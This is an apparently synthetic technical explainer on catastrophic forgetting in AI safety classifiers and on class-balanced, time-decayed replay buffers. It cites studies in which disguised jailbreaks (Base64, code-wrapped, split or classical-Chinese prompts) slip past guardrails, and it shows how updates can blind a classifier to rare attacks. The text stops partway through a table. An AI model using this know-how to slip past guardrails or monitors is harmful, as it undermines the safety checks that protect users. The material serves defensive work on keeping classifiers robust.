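# Catastrophic forgetting in safety classifiers and the use of class-balanced, time-decayed replay

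## Safety classifiers and why they are updated

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or harmful, or assigns them to attack categories, so that a system can block the harmful ones or pass them to a reviewer. An attack category is a group of attacks that share a technique or an aim, such as prompts hidden in an encoding or the members of one malware family. Attackers change their methods, so operators keep training their classifiers on newly collected data. This training can damage abilities the classifier already had, and a large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The attack categories most at risk are those that have become rare in recent traffic, because the new data contain few examples of them.

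Experience replay, a common remedy for catastrophic forgetting, mixes stored examples from earlier data into each round of training. The replay buffer that holds these examples has limited space. A class-balanced buffer divides that space among categories as equally as the data allow. Time decay makes an example less likely to stay in the buffer, or to appear in training, as it ages. The two rules conflict when an attack is rare and was last seen long ago, because balancing protects its examples while decay makes them less likely to be kept or used.

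### What goes in and what comes out

A guardrail is a safety classifier that checks the input or output of a language model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen Team that takes a user's prompt or a model's response, together with a written safety policy. It labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. One category, jailbreak, applies only to prompts and covers attempts to get around a model's safety rules by careful wording. "Controversial" marks content on which policies differ, so a strict operator can treat it as unsafe and a lenient one as safe.

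A network intrusion detector does the same job on numbers instead of text. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes as input a single network flow, which is one exchange of packets between two machines. Each flow is described by 78 features, including packet counts, byte counts and the gaps between packets. The detector returns a probability for each class it has learned, up to eight in all: benign traffic and seven kinds of attack. The data come from CICIDS2017, a public benchmark, and the classes are very uneven in size. Of 1,138,612 flows, about 77% are benign, 231,073 belong to a flooding attack called DoS Hulk, and 11 belong to Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in a widely used encryption library.

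### Why a fixed classifier falls behind

Developers train a guardrail on the attacks that existed when they collected the data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe prompts in three ways without changing its intent. Llama Guard, Meta's open guardrail, caught 72% of the plain versions. It caught 50% when a template split the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, 20% when the request sat inside program code, and 12% when the text was in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

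The passage of time has a similar, slower effect. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and ran it on the following nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Part of that drift is simulated, because about 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks are random daily draws from 76 prompts on a sharing site, weighted by the votes each prompt had or was gaining. However, the prompts and the record of when each became popular are real.

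New attacks do not always look like attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the production guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and separates novelty of form from novelty of content. A harmful request rewritten in classical Chinese is new in form, while a request for help with running a gambling scheme is new in content but ordinary in phrasing. Before its updates, the guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones.

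### From logged traffic to a new release

To update a deployed classifier, engineers select examples from a log of its traffic, label them, train on them, test the result and release it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the early steps as OpenAI practised them at the time. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the current classifier. Annotators could label only a small part of the sample. The team chose some items at random, some because their score for a category exceeded a threshold, and some because the score was near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

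A model can also supply the labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents in which a stronger judge model reviews interactions without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Independent adjudication then settles the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The developers mostly respond to errors by refining a written list of permitted and forbidden intents rather than changing the classifier's weights.

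Sangfor's pipeline covers the later steps. Once the company's security team has confirmed a new threat and gathered at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples based on it, half harmful and half harmless. The pipeline filters these, trains a new version of the classifier, and tests it on the new threat and on held-out data for each earlier one. Automatic release requires an F1 score (defined below) of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and a drop of no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Ming and colleagues report that a round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the manual route. Between April and June 2026, the pipeline resolved 14 of 15 new threats without the security team taking over.

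Sangfor trains each version from a base model on all the data it has retained. Incremental fine-tuning, which AdaptiveGuard uses, instead starts from the deployed model's current weights and trains on newly collected data. Each update takes less compute, but gaps in the new data matter far more.

Those gaps start with the traffic, where some kinds of harmful content are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. They found many more self-harm examples when they used the classifier's scores to help choose what to label. Self-harm made up 0.09% of randomly chosen examples and 1.85% of those chosen by their mixed strategy, or about 2 and 37 examples in a batch of 2,000.

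The scores, however, come from the classifier that needs the update. An attack that it confidently rates as harmless can reach the annotators only through the random part of the sample, in proportion to its tiny share of traffic. If an earlier update has weakened the classifier on some category, the next selection will probably contain fewer examples of that category, and training on that selection can weaken the classifier further. Staged systems can have a similar gap. The production classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) run a more compute-intensive check only on content that a lighter first check has flagged, so a training set drawn only from the second check's results would contain nothing that the first check missed.

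Labelling also skews the training data. Piet and colleagues had their detector label its own incoming data and retrained it every week on everything gathered so far. When it started with a month of human-labelled data, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same as with true labels throughout. When it started with only a week, it caught 97.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with true labels. To save money, they also tried retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, no better than the 98.0% of a detector they never retrained.

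### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it learns in one shared set of weights, and training on new data changes those weights, which can damage earlier learning. Researchers expected some loss, but in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that it might be mild because the effects of many small changes on earlier learning would mostly cancel out. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found severe loss in a small network. They taught it the sums that involve one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, and then the sums that involve two. After a single learning trial on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. Roger Ratcliff reported the same collapse in models of recognition memory in 1990, and it also occurred in larger networks.

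McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was much worse than anything seen in people, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The same network can learn both tasks if training interleaves examples of the two, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

Freezing a classifier's weights would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning. Measures that protect old knowledge often make new knowledge harder to acquire, a conflict researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. An average score alone cannot show whether an updated classifier has forgotten old attacks or failed to learn new ones, because a classifier that catches every old attack and no new ones has the same average as one that catches only the new ones.

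Experience replay is a practical way to approximate interleaved training. The operator keeps a limited store of earlier examples and trains each update on the new data together with examples from the store. In its simplest form, training minimises L_total = L_current + L_replay, where L_current is the model's error on the new data and L_replay is its error on the stored examples. A weight on either term can shift the balance. Replay dates back to work on "rehearsal" in the 1990s, and van de Ven and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely used approach to learning from changing data. Fairly small amounts of replay can be enough, since learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it.

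### New classes and fixed labels

The early experiments taught a network one task and then another, but updates to a deployed classifier take more varied forms. They differ mainly in what happens to the list of possible labels. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses the term class-incremental learning for cases where the list grows. For example, the intrusion detector of Ariffin and colleagues starts with benign traffic and one attack class, then gains two attack classes at each of three updates, with a new output unit for every class added. This is difficult because the detector must tell apart attacks that never appeared together in the same batch of new data. Benign traffic appears only at the start in one version of the experiment and returns at every update in another. The second version is closer to what a working network produces.

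In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the inputs change. AdaptiveGuard, for instance, classifies inputs as "safe" or "unsafe" even as jailbreaks change. Some systems mix the two settings. Sangfor's guardrail, for example, keeps a fixed harmful-or-harmless verdict and also returns a coarse category of harm.

This distinction limits how well results from one scheme apply to the other. When van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran the same image-recognition tests under both schemes, the difficulty and the effectiveness of the various remedies changed substantially. A method that keeps an intrusion detector from forgetting whole classes may therefore help much less with a guardrail that has two fixed labels. Forgetting is also harder to notice in such a guardrail. Every update includes new examples of "unsafe", so the classifier can still perform well on that label overall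 while forgetting how to detect one kind of attack.

### Recall, precision and F1

Whether an operator notices forgetting depends on the metric they use. The table below uses invented figures for a classifier tested on 1,000 inputs just after an update. Rows show the true category, and columns show the label the classifier assigned.

| True category | Benign | Role-play jailbreak | Encoded prompt | Total |
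|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 891 | 9 | 0 | 900 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 9 | 81 | 0 | 90 |
| Encoded prompt | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Recall is the share of real cases of a category that the classifier catches. For encoded prompts it is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive calls that are right. For encoded prompts it is 100%, because both inputs given that label really were encoded prompts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays low if either part is low, and for encoded prompts it is 0.33. Yang and colleagues report a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5% for spotting unfamiliar jailbreaks, for an F1 of 96.1%.

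Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all categories, with each category weighted equally regardless of size. In the table, the scores are 0.99 for benign inputs, 0.90 for role-play and 0.33 for encoded prompts, so macro-F1 is 0.74. Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs labeled correctly, is 97.4%. Suppose that before the update the classifier had caught nine of the ten encoded prompts and labeled the other as benign, with all other results unchanged. Accuracy would have been 98.1% and macro-F1 0.95. Accuracy would then have fallen by less than a point, even though the classifier had lost most of its ability to detect encoded prompts. Macro-F1 shows this loss clearly, but with only ten encoded prompts, a single error also changes it substantially.

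Testers cannot compute F1 for each attack category if a guardrail outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", because a false alarm on a harmless prompt belongs to no category. They can still compute recall by category if they know which attack each harmful test prompt represents. When the two kinds of attack in the table are merged into a single "unsafe" label, recall falls from 90% before the update to 83% after it. An operator might accept that drop because the guardrail had learned something new, without knowing that recall on encoded prompts had fallen from 90% to 20%.

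## How training on recent data erases rare attack types

Three things can lower an updated classifier's recall on a rare attack. The new data may contain no examples of the attack, or so few that the classifier learns to assign it a lower probability. The update may also damage the internal features the classifier used to detect it. More than one of these can happen in a single update, and fixing one may not fix the others.

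### What the gradient does to an absent class

A neural classifier turns an input into a list of numbers, its features h. The last layer then computes a raw score for each class c, called a logit: z_c = w_c · h + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant called the bias. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

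Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Substituting the softmax formula gives L = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k). The derivative of this with respect to a logit is

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 if c is the correct class, and p_c if it is not.

The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so each example raises the logit of its own class and lowers all the others. Suppose a guardrail with three classes receives a role-play jailbreak and assigns probabilities of 0.2 to benign, 0.7 to role-play and 0.1 to encoded prompts. The gradients are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, so the role-play logit rises and the other two fall. Only an encoded prompt can raise the encoded-prompt logit directly, and if the new data contain none, every example pushes it down.

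In *SS-IL*, Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) identify this gradient as the root cause of the bias towards new classes. They trained an image classifier on ten successive batches of 100 classes, with a store of 10,000 older images. By the last batch, the store held about 11 images for each old class, and the classifier's predictions for images of older classes were heavily biased towards classes in the newest batch.

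How much the classifier forgets an old attack depends on what the new inputs look like. A new example with features h changes the weights of an absent class by −η p_c h and its bias by −η p_c, where η is the learning rate and p_c is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. For an old attack with features h′, the logit of its class therefore falls by η p_c (h · h′ + 1). This drop is largest when the new input resembles the old attack, because both p_c and h · h′ are then high. A harmless prompt containing Base64 text would lower the encoded-prompt logit far more than a question about cooking would. The updates shrink as p_c approaches zero on the new data, so the logit falls more slowly as training continues.

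### The shift in class frequency

More often, a category becomes rare without vanishing. Its few examples then push its logit up while all the others push it down. For the bias b_c, the average gradient over the training data is the average predicted probability of class c minus the class's share of the data, so the bias stops changing when the two are equal. If encoded prompts fall from 1% of the training data to 0.01%, training will tend to lower the average predicted probability of that class by a factor of 100 too.

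Bayes' theorem gives the effect on a single input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains that the new probability of a class is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. An encoded prompt that scored 0.90 had odds of 9 to 1. The category's odds in the data have fallen from 0.01/0.99 to 0.0001/0.9999, a factor of about 101, so the prompt's odds fall to 9/101, or 0.089, and its score falls to 0.08. A prompt that had scored 0.99 would end just below 0.50, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would keep catching only the prompts that had scored above 0.99.

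This calculation assumes that the attack looks the same as before and that the classifier has fully adjusted to the new frequencies. If so, 0.08 is the right probability for data with the new mix. But it is a poor basis for deciding what to block, because a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm and attackers can reuse an old method at any time.

A short update may be enough to absorb much of the shift. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn how common each label is, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for simple linear networks with bias terms and observed it in image classifiers. Their networks started from scratch, so the result is only weak evidence about a classifier that is already trained.

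*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how far class frequency alone can skew predictions. A network learned 100 image classes in ten rounds and was tested on equal numbers of images from each round. After plain fine-tuning, it assigned every test image to the last round's classes. Experience replay reduced that share to about 38%, still well above the true share of 10%. Adjusting the logits for class frequency during training brought predictions close to the true shares and improved accuracy, so much of the bias that remained under replay came from frequency.

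Forgetting also increases with the time since a class last appeared. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025), where classes return at intervals, the increase was roughly proportional for three methods. Freezing the last-layer weights of absent classes removed much of this recency bias.

### Drift in the internal features

Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which compute the features that the last layer uses. Suppose one combination of features responds to Base64 text. If nothing in the new data depends on that combination, an update can alter it without raising the training loss. Even if the last layer's weights for detecting encoded prompts are unchanged, they now receive different inputs.

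Researchers use a linear probe to distinguish damage to a network's features from damage to its last layer. They freeze the updated network, train a new last layer on labelled examples of the old classes, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy recovers, the features still carry the information, and the accuracy loss came from the old last layer.

*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) applied this test to text classifiers built on pre-trained language models. On a task of sorting user requests by intent, accuracy fell from about 98% to 10% over 15 rounds of fine-tuning, while probe accuracy barely fell after the second round. The features were still usable, but the weights for the old classes had moved and were no longer aligned with them. This is encouraging for guardrails built on language models, but the probe needed labelled examples from every round, so an operator who has discarded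 the old examples cannot repair a classifier this way.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) varied the size of the replay buffer in image classifiers and measured forgetting in both the features and the last layer. Small buffers kept the features separable, but the last layer needed much larger ones, and the gap between the two kinds of forgetting closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. They attribute this to the few stored examples bunching tightly together in feature space during training. Many different boundaries then classify those examples perfectly, but most of these boundaries are wrong for the wider category. Networks that started from pre-trained weights showed very little forgetting in their features, even with minimal replay.

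Guard models can suffer either kind of damage. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of general instruction-following. In IBM's Granite Guardian, the average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts became indistinguishable. In WildGuard, an open-source model, these averages stayed as far apart as before, yet the model rejected far fewer harmful prompts. The behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts. The training data also had no safety labels, so a routine update on labelled traffic could do less harm.

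Some feature changes hide knowledge without destroying it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old facts' representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. Their relative positions hardly changed, and subtracting the shift removed the collapse. The later decline came from small, accumulating changes specific to each fact.

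These experiments tested factual recall, but an update dominated by one or two labels might cause a similar shared shift in a safety classifier. If so, a test at a single point in training could overstate how much the classifier has permanently lost. The test would still correctly measure what the classifier would miss if released at that point.

The longer an attack type is missing from training, the harder it is to recover. In *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026), a linear transformation of an image classifier's features often restored information that seemed lost, but it tended to restore less as the classifier was trained on more tasks. Retraining only the last layer may therefore not be enough to recover a category that was left out of ten updates.

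### How this differs from ordinary class imbalance

A classifier can also perform poorly on rare classes when a developer trains it once on a fixed dataset. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that recall on the rare class fell to 0% early in training and rose later, once the network had learned the common class. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) gives a theory of this initial drop. The common class contributes most of the gradient, so the first training steps improve performance on that class and worsen it on the rare class.

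More training eventually helps in that setting, because the rare examples stay in the data and keep contributing to the gradient, but it can take a long time. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on a majority group alone, then added a minority that made up about 3% of the data. The network needed another 469 passes through the data to reach the solution that fitted both groups, yet its weights had moved by only about 0.6% of their overall size. If the two solutions are also close together in a safety classifier, a small change to the weights could be enough to make it miss a rare attack it used to catch.

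In incremental fine-tuning, the classifier has usually learned the rare attack well earlier, but the examples it learned from are no longer in the training data. Training longer on the new data cannot restore those examples, and it allows more drift. Heavier weighting cannot help either, because a category with no examples contributes nothing to the loss at any weight.

The imbalance can also worsen from one update to the next. *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Suppose each new class arrives with 500 examples, and a buffer of 2,000 examples is split evenly among the old classes. With 20 old classes, the buffer holds 100 examples of each and the ratio is 5; with 100 old classes, it holds 20 of each and the ratio rises to 25.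 In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell as the ratio rose, but the number of classes to distinguish also grew, which would lower accuracy by itself.

Classes that are rare from the start can be forgotten more than common ones. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020) found this in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, where they taught a network 70 kinds of object in four stages, with very uneven numbers of images. It happened both with replay from a buffer that copied the uneven mix and with a method that penalised changes to important weights. Besides the gradient, Kim and colleagues point to weak features as a reason, because the rare classes had too few examples to form clear groups in feature space.

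### Which remedy reaches which cause

| Cause | Remedies that reach it | Remedies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Storing old examples or writing new ones | Heavier weights, when there is nothing to weight |
| Changed class frequencies | Balanced sampling, heavier weights, corrected scores | Replay that copies the frequencies of recent traffic |
| Feature drift | Replay, freezing early layers, limiting weight changes | Corrected scores |

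Some form of replay appears in all three rows, which helps explain its popularity. Its effect on each cause depends on how many examples it supplies and in what proportions. A few stored attacks may preserve the features, as Lanzillotta and colleagues found, but still leave the last layer badly aligned.

Freezing layers takes fewer resources when most of the damage comes from early layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt a model's ability to apply what it still knows. Freezing the bottom layers substantially improved performance in four continual-learning settings, but it does not stop the last layer from learning new class frequencies.

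Other methods prevent training on new data from pushing down the scores of old classes. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a "labels trick" that computes the loss only over classes present in the current batch, so absent classes receive no gradient. Ahn and colleagues use separate softmax functions for old and new classes. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) restricts the loss on incoming data to the incoming classes but treats replayed data differently, which also reduces the disruption of old features when new classes arrive. Huang and colleagues object that separating the gradients of old and new classes leaves the boundary between them unclear. For a safety classifier, that could be the boundary between an old attack and new benign traffic.

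Some classes are forgotten more than others even when all are replayed equally. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found that image classes with similar accuracy before an update could differ widely after it. The paper traced the difference to some old classes' resemblance to new ones, which fits the gradient calculation above. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) confirmed the unevenness across many set-ups with equal numbers of stored examples per class. In 12% of updates, the network heavily forgot the worst-hit class but scored slightly better on the least affected class than when it first learned it.

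However, Tamajo and colleagues found that resemblance before the update predicted forgetting only weakly in later rounds. On one benchmark, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.25 by the third round. A better predictor was the difference between the last-layer gradient from a class's stored examples and the gradient its full original data would have given. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an operator should consider how well stored examples represent an attack category as well as how many there are.

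### When the rare attack has no label of its own

Much of this reasoning assumes that each attack category has its own logit. A guardrail that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no separate logit for encoded prompts. Common jailbreaks in the new data still raise the "unsafe" logit, but they mainly strengthen its link to the features of those jailbreaks. The features of encoded text may appear in the new data almost entirely in harmless inputs, and each of these inputs weakens their link to "unsafe".

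The same frequency calculation applies within a single attack type. Suppose a guardrail can detect Base64 but cannot decode it. In the old data, 90 of every 100 Base64 inputs were harmful, so it gives such inputs an "unsafe" score of 0.90. Harmful ones then become a hundred times rarer, while harmless ones stay as common as before. There are now on average 0.9 harmful inputs for every 10 harmless ones, and the score falls to 0.9/10.9, or 0.08. This is the same drop as in the earlier example, but here the overall share of "unsafe" examples can stay the same if role-play jailbreaks replace the encoded ones.

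If safe and unsafe examples were already equally common, balancing the two labels would change nothing. The operator has to identify the harmful encoded prompts and give them more weight. In this example, a hundredfold weight would restore the score of 0.90. A much larger weight would make the guardrail block nearly all Base64 inputs, including harmless ones, so the harmless ones need their own group too. Methods that leave absent classes out of the loss don't help either, because nearly every batch contains both labels.

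Experiments disagree on how serious forgetting is when the labels stay fixed. Lesort, George and Rish argue in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that the last layer is usually less prone to catastrophic forgetting in this setting, because training includes all the labels together and can adjust their weights jointly. One of their tests kept 20 broad image labels fixed while changing the kinds of object under each label, much as the kinds of attack labelled "unsafe" change. But they froze the earlier layers, so the features could not drift. Lanzillotta and colleagues let the features drift and found high feature loss even with fixed labels, similar to the loss with new classes. Fixed labels may therefore reduce forgetting in the last layer without protecting the features.

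Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proved that ordinary training can produce a classifier that gets almost every example in a rare, hidden subgroup wrong. In their example, each of two labels contains a common subgroup and a rare one, whose share is α. As α approaches zero, a linear classifier's accuracy on its worst subgroup falls towards zero at least as fast as α. If training instead uses subgroup labels to minimise the worst subgroup's error, accuracy approaches 100%. The proof covers specially constructed data, but similar failures occur in practice. Sohoni and colleagues cite a chest X-ray classifier that was much worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. A drain treats the condition, so detection mattered most for the patients without one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning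 for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, some of them rare.

If attack labels are missing, clustering can supply rough substitutes. Sohoni and colleagues trained a classifier on the broad labels, grouped the examples by their internal features, and retrained to improve the worst group. Across four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subgroup by an average of 22%, compared with 51% when they used the real subgroup labels. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, so the researchers split the data into more clusters and filtered out the spurious ones. Clustering could miss a new or very rare attack for the same reason.

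When analysts know an example's attack category, the operator can store that label with the example and use it to decide which examples to keep in the replay buffer and how often to replay them. The classifier can still be trained on just "safe" and "unsafe", so the guardrail's output doesn't change.

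## Choosing which examples the buffer keeps

If a replay buffer keeps examples purely at random, it will often contain no examples of a rare attack, and replay then cannot keep the classifier from forgetting that attack. Experiments on images show large gains from using category labels to reserve space for rare classes. Evidence from security data is more limited, and label errors can undo much of the benefit.

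### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling, which the computer scientist Jeffrey Vitter described in 1985, keeps a uniformly random sample of a stream without knowing in advance how long the stream will be. For a buffer with m slots, it works as follows:

1. Store each of the first m examples.
2. When the nth example arrives, with n greater than m, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is m or less, put the new example in the slot with that number and discard the old one. Otherwise, discard the new example.

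The nth example therefore enters the buffer with probability m/n. Each stored example is replaced at this step with probability 1/n, so it stays with probability (n − 1)/n. If an earlier example had probability m/(n − 1) of being in the buffer before the step, its probability afterwards is m/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = m/n, the same as the nth example's. This holds at every step, so all examples seen so far are always equally likely to be in the buffer.

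Giving every example an equal chance of being kept works badly for rare categories. Suppose the buffer has 1,000 slots and the stream contains 100,000 labelled prompts, made up of 90,000 benign prompts, 9,950 role-play jailbreaks and 50 encoded prompts. Each prompt has a 1% chance of being in the buffer at the end, so the buffer keeps an average of 0.5 encoded prompts. The chance of keeping none is about 0.99^50, or 60%, and the chance of keeping exactly one is about 31%.

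The buffer would have to be much larger to keep encoded prompts reliably. It would need about 5,800 slots for a 95% chance of keeping at least one, and 40,000 to keep 20 on average. The odds also get worse after the attack disappears from traffic. If the stream grows to a million prompts with no new encoded ones, the expected number of encoded prompts in the 1,000-slot buffer falls to 0.05.

### Class-balancing reservoir sampling

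Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, proposed a version that uses class labels, called class-balancing reservoir sampling (CBRS). It relies on two definitions. The largest class is the one with the most examples in the buffer, and several classes can tie for this. A class becomes "full" when it is the largest, and it stays full from then on, even if it later shrinks. For each new example, the algorithm does the following:

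1. If the buffer has an empty slot, store the example.
2. If there is no empty slot, check whether the example's class is full.
3. If the class is not full, pick a random stored example from the largest class and overwrite it with the new one.
4. If the class is full, look up m_c, the number of examples of that class in the buffer, and n_c, the number that have arrived so far. With probability m_c/n_c, overwrite a random stored example of the same class. Otherwise, discard the new example.

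Step 3 moves space from the largest class to smaller ones. Step 4 is reservoir sampling within a single class. The class's share of the buffer stays the same, and its stored examples remain a random sample of all those that have arrived. An attack's oldest examples are therefore as likely to stay as its newest, unless the operator adds time decay.

In the example above, the buffer first fills with about 900 benign prompts, 100 role-play jailbreaks and perhaps one encoded prompt. New role-play jailbreaks then replace benign prompts until the two classes are the same size. Each new encoded prompt replaces an example from whichever of those two classes is larger. By the end, the buffer holds all 50 encoded prompts and about 475 examples from each of the other two classes.

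CBRS guarantees this outcome for any class that is small enough. If the stream contains C classes, the buffer keeps every example of a class with fewer than m/C examples. When the buffer has no empty slots, its largest class must hold at least m/C examples, because otherwise the C classes could not fill all m slots. A class with fewer than m/C examples in the whole stream can therefore never be the largest, so it never becomes full. Step 3 then stores each of its examples as it arrives, and no step removes them.

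The argument works only if the algorithm starts marking classes as full after the buffer has filled. *D-CBRS* (2022), which extends the method, describes it this way, but the original definition does not state the timing explicitly. If a programmer applied the definition from the start, the class of the first example would immediately count as the largest and stay marked as full permanently. If that example were an encoded prompt, its class could end up with too little space in the buffer.

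The guarantee also weakens as the number of categories grows. With 1,000 slots, it covers categories of up to 333 examples when there are three, but only those with fewer than 25 when there are 40. It applies only to labeled examples that reach the buffer, so it cannot cover attacks that annotators never saw.

Using equal shares means assuming that all classes are equally hard to learn and equally important. Chrysakis and Moens do so for lack of better information and say that an operator who knows more can easily change the shares. The assumption is doubtful for a safety classifier. In the example, benign prompts make up 90% of the stream but under half of the buffer, although they probably vary far more than any one attack. A small sample may leave out some harmless uses and lead to false alarms. New traffic supplies plenty of benign examples at each update, which should limit the problem.

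### What balancing gained on image streams

Chrysakis and Moens tested the method on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). For each dataset they made ten streams by randomly choosing what share of each class's images to keep, from 1% to 100%. The largest classes were therefore up to 100 times the size of the smallest, and some CIFAR-100 classes had only five images. The classes arrived one after another, and the network could revisit earlier images only through the buffer, which held 500 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

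The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on each dataset's standard test set. Gradient-based selection stores examples with dissimilar effects on the network.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Reservoir sampling | 67.9 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 28.1 |
| Gradient-based selection | 74.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 23.0 |
| CBRS | 83.3 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 40.2 |

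CBRS was the most accurate on all four and took about as long to run as reservoir sampling. Its only extra storage was an index of which slots belonged to which class, which added at most 0.13% to the buffer's size.

CBRS's advantage over reservoir sampling shrank as the buffer grew. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 12.8 points with 100 slots, 11.5 with 500, 8.5 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 5,000, where the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. Each stream had about 17,500 images, with only 60 in each of the two rarest classes. Of the 60 images in each rare class, reservoir sampling would keep on average fewer than two in a buffer of 500, but about 17 in a buffer of 5,000. An operator who can store more than a quarter of all past data may therefore gain little from balancing, but few operators of busy systems can label and store that much.

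All the methods in these comparisons used weighted replay, which draws stored examples from small classes more often. To separate the effect of weighting from that of storage, Chrysakis and Moens also ran the methods without it. On MNIST with 1,000 slots, weighting raised the accuracy of reservoir sampling from 71.3% to 76.3% and that of CBRS from 86.0% to 86.1%. Replaying the few rare examples in an unbalanced buffer more often therefore closed only about a third of the gap between reservoir sampling and CBRS on MNIST, and about an eighth on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding that a handful of stored examples leaves the boundaries of a class poorly defined.

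With 5,000 slots, weighting also helped CBRS, raising its accuracy on MNIST from 85.6% to 90.3%. A large buffer soon contains every example from the rare classes, and examples from common classes fill the remaining slots. The buffer is then imbalanced again, which replay weights can partly correct.

These are strong results for a simple change, but the streams differ from security traffic. Each class in the streams appeared once and never returned, whereas in security traffic benign examples are always present and attacks come and go. The accuracy figures are also averages over all classes, so they do not measure how well the network remembered the rarest ones.

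### Very unequal rare categories

CBRS chooses which class loses a slot based only on the buffer's current contents. Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma (2023) argue in *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection* that this is a flaw when rare categories differ greatly in size. In CICIDS-2018, a public dataset of network traffic, the most common attack has about 2.1 million more examples than SQL injection, one of the rarest.

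A buffer of 1,500 slots illustrates the problem. It holds 270 examples of benign traffic, 270 of each of four attacks, and 150 of a fifth attack. The table shows what happens when ten more examples of the fifth attack arrive.

| Class | Seen in the stream | In the buffer before | After CBRS | After the extended rule |
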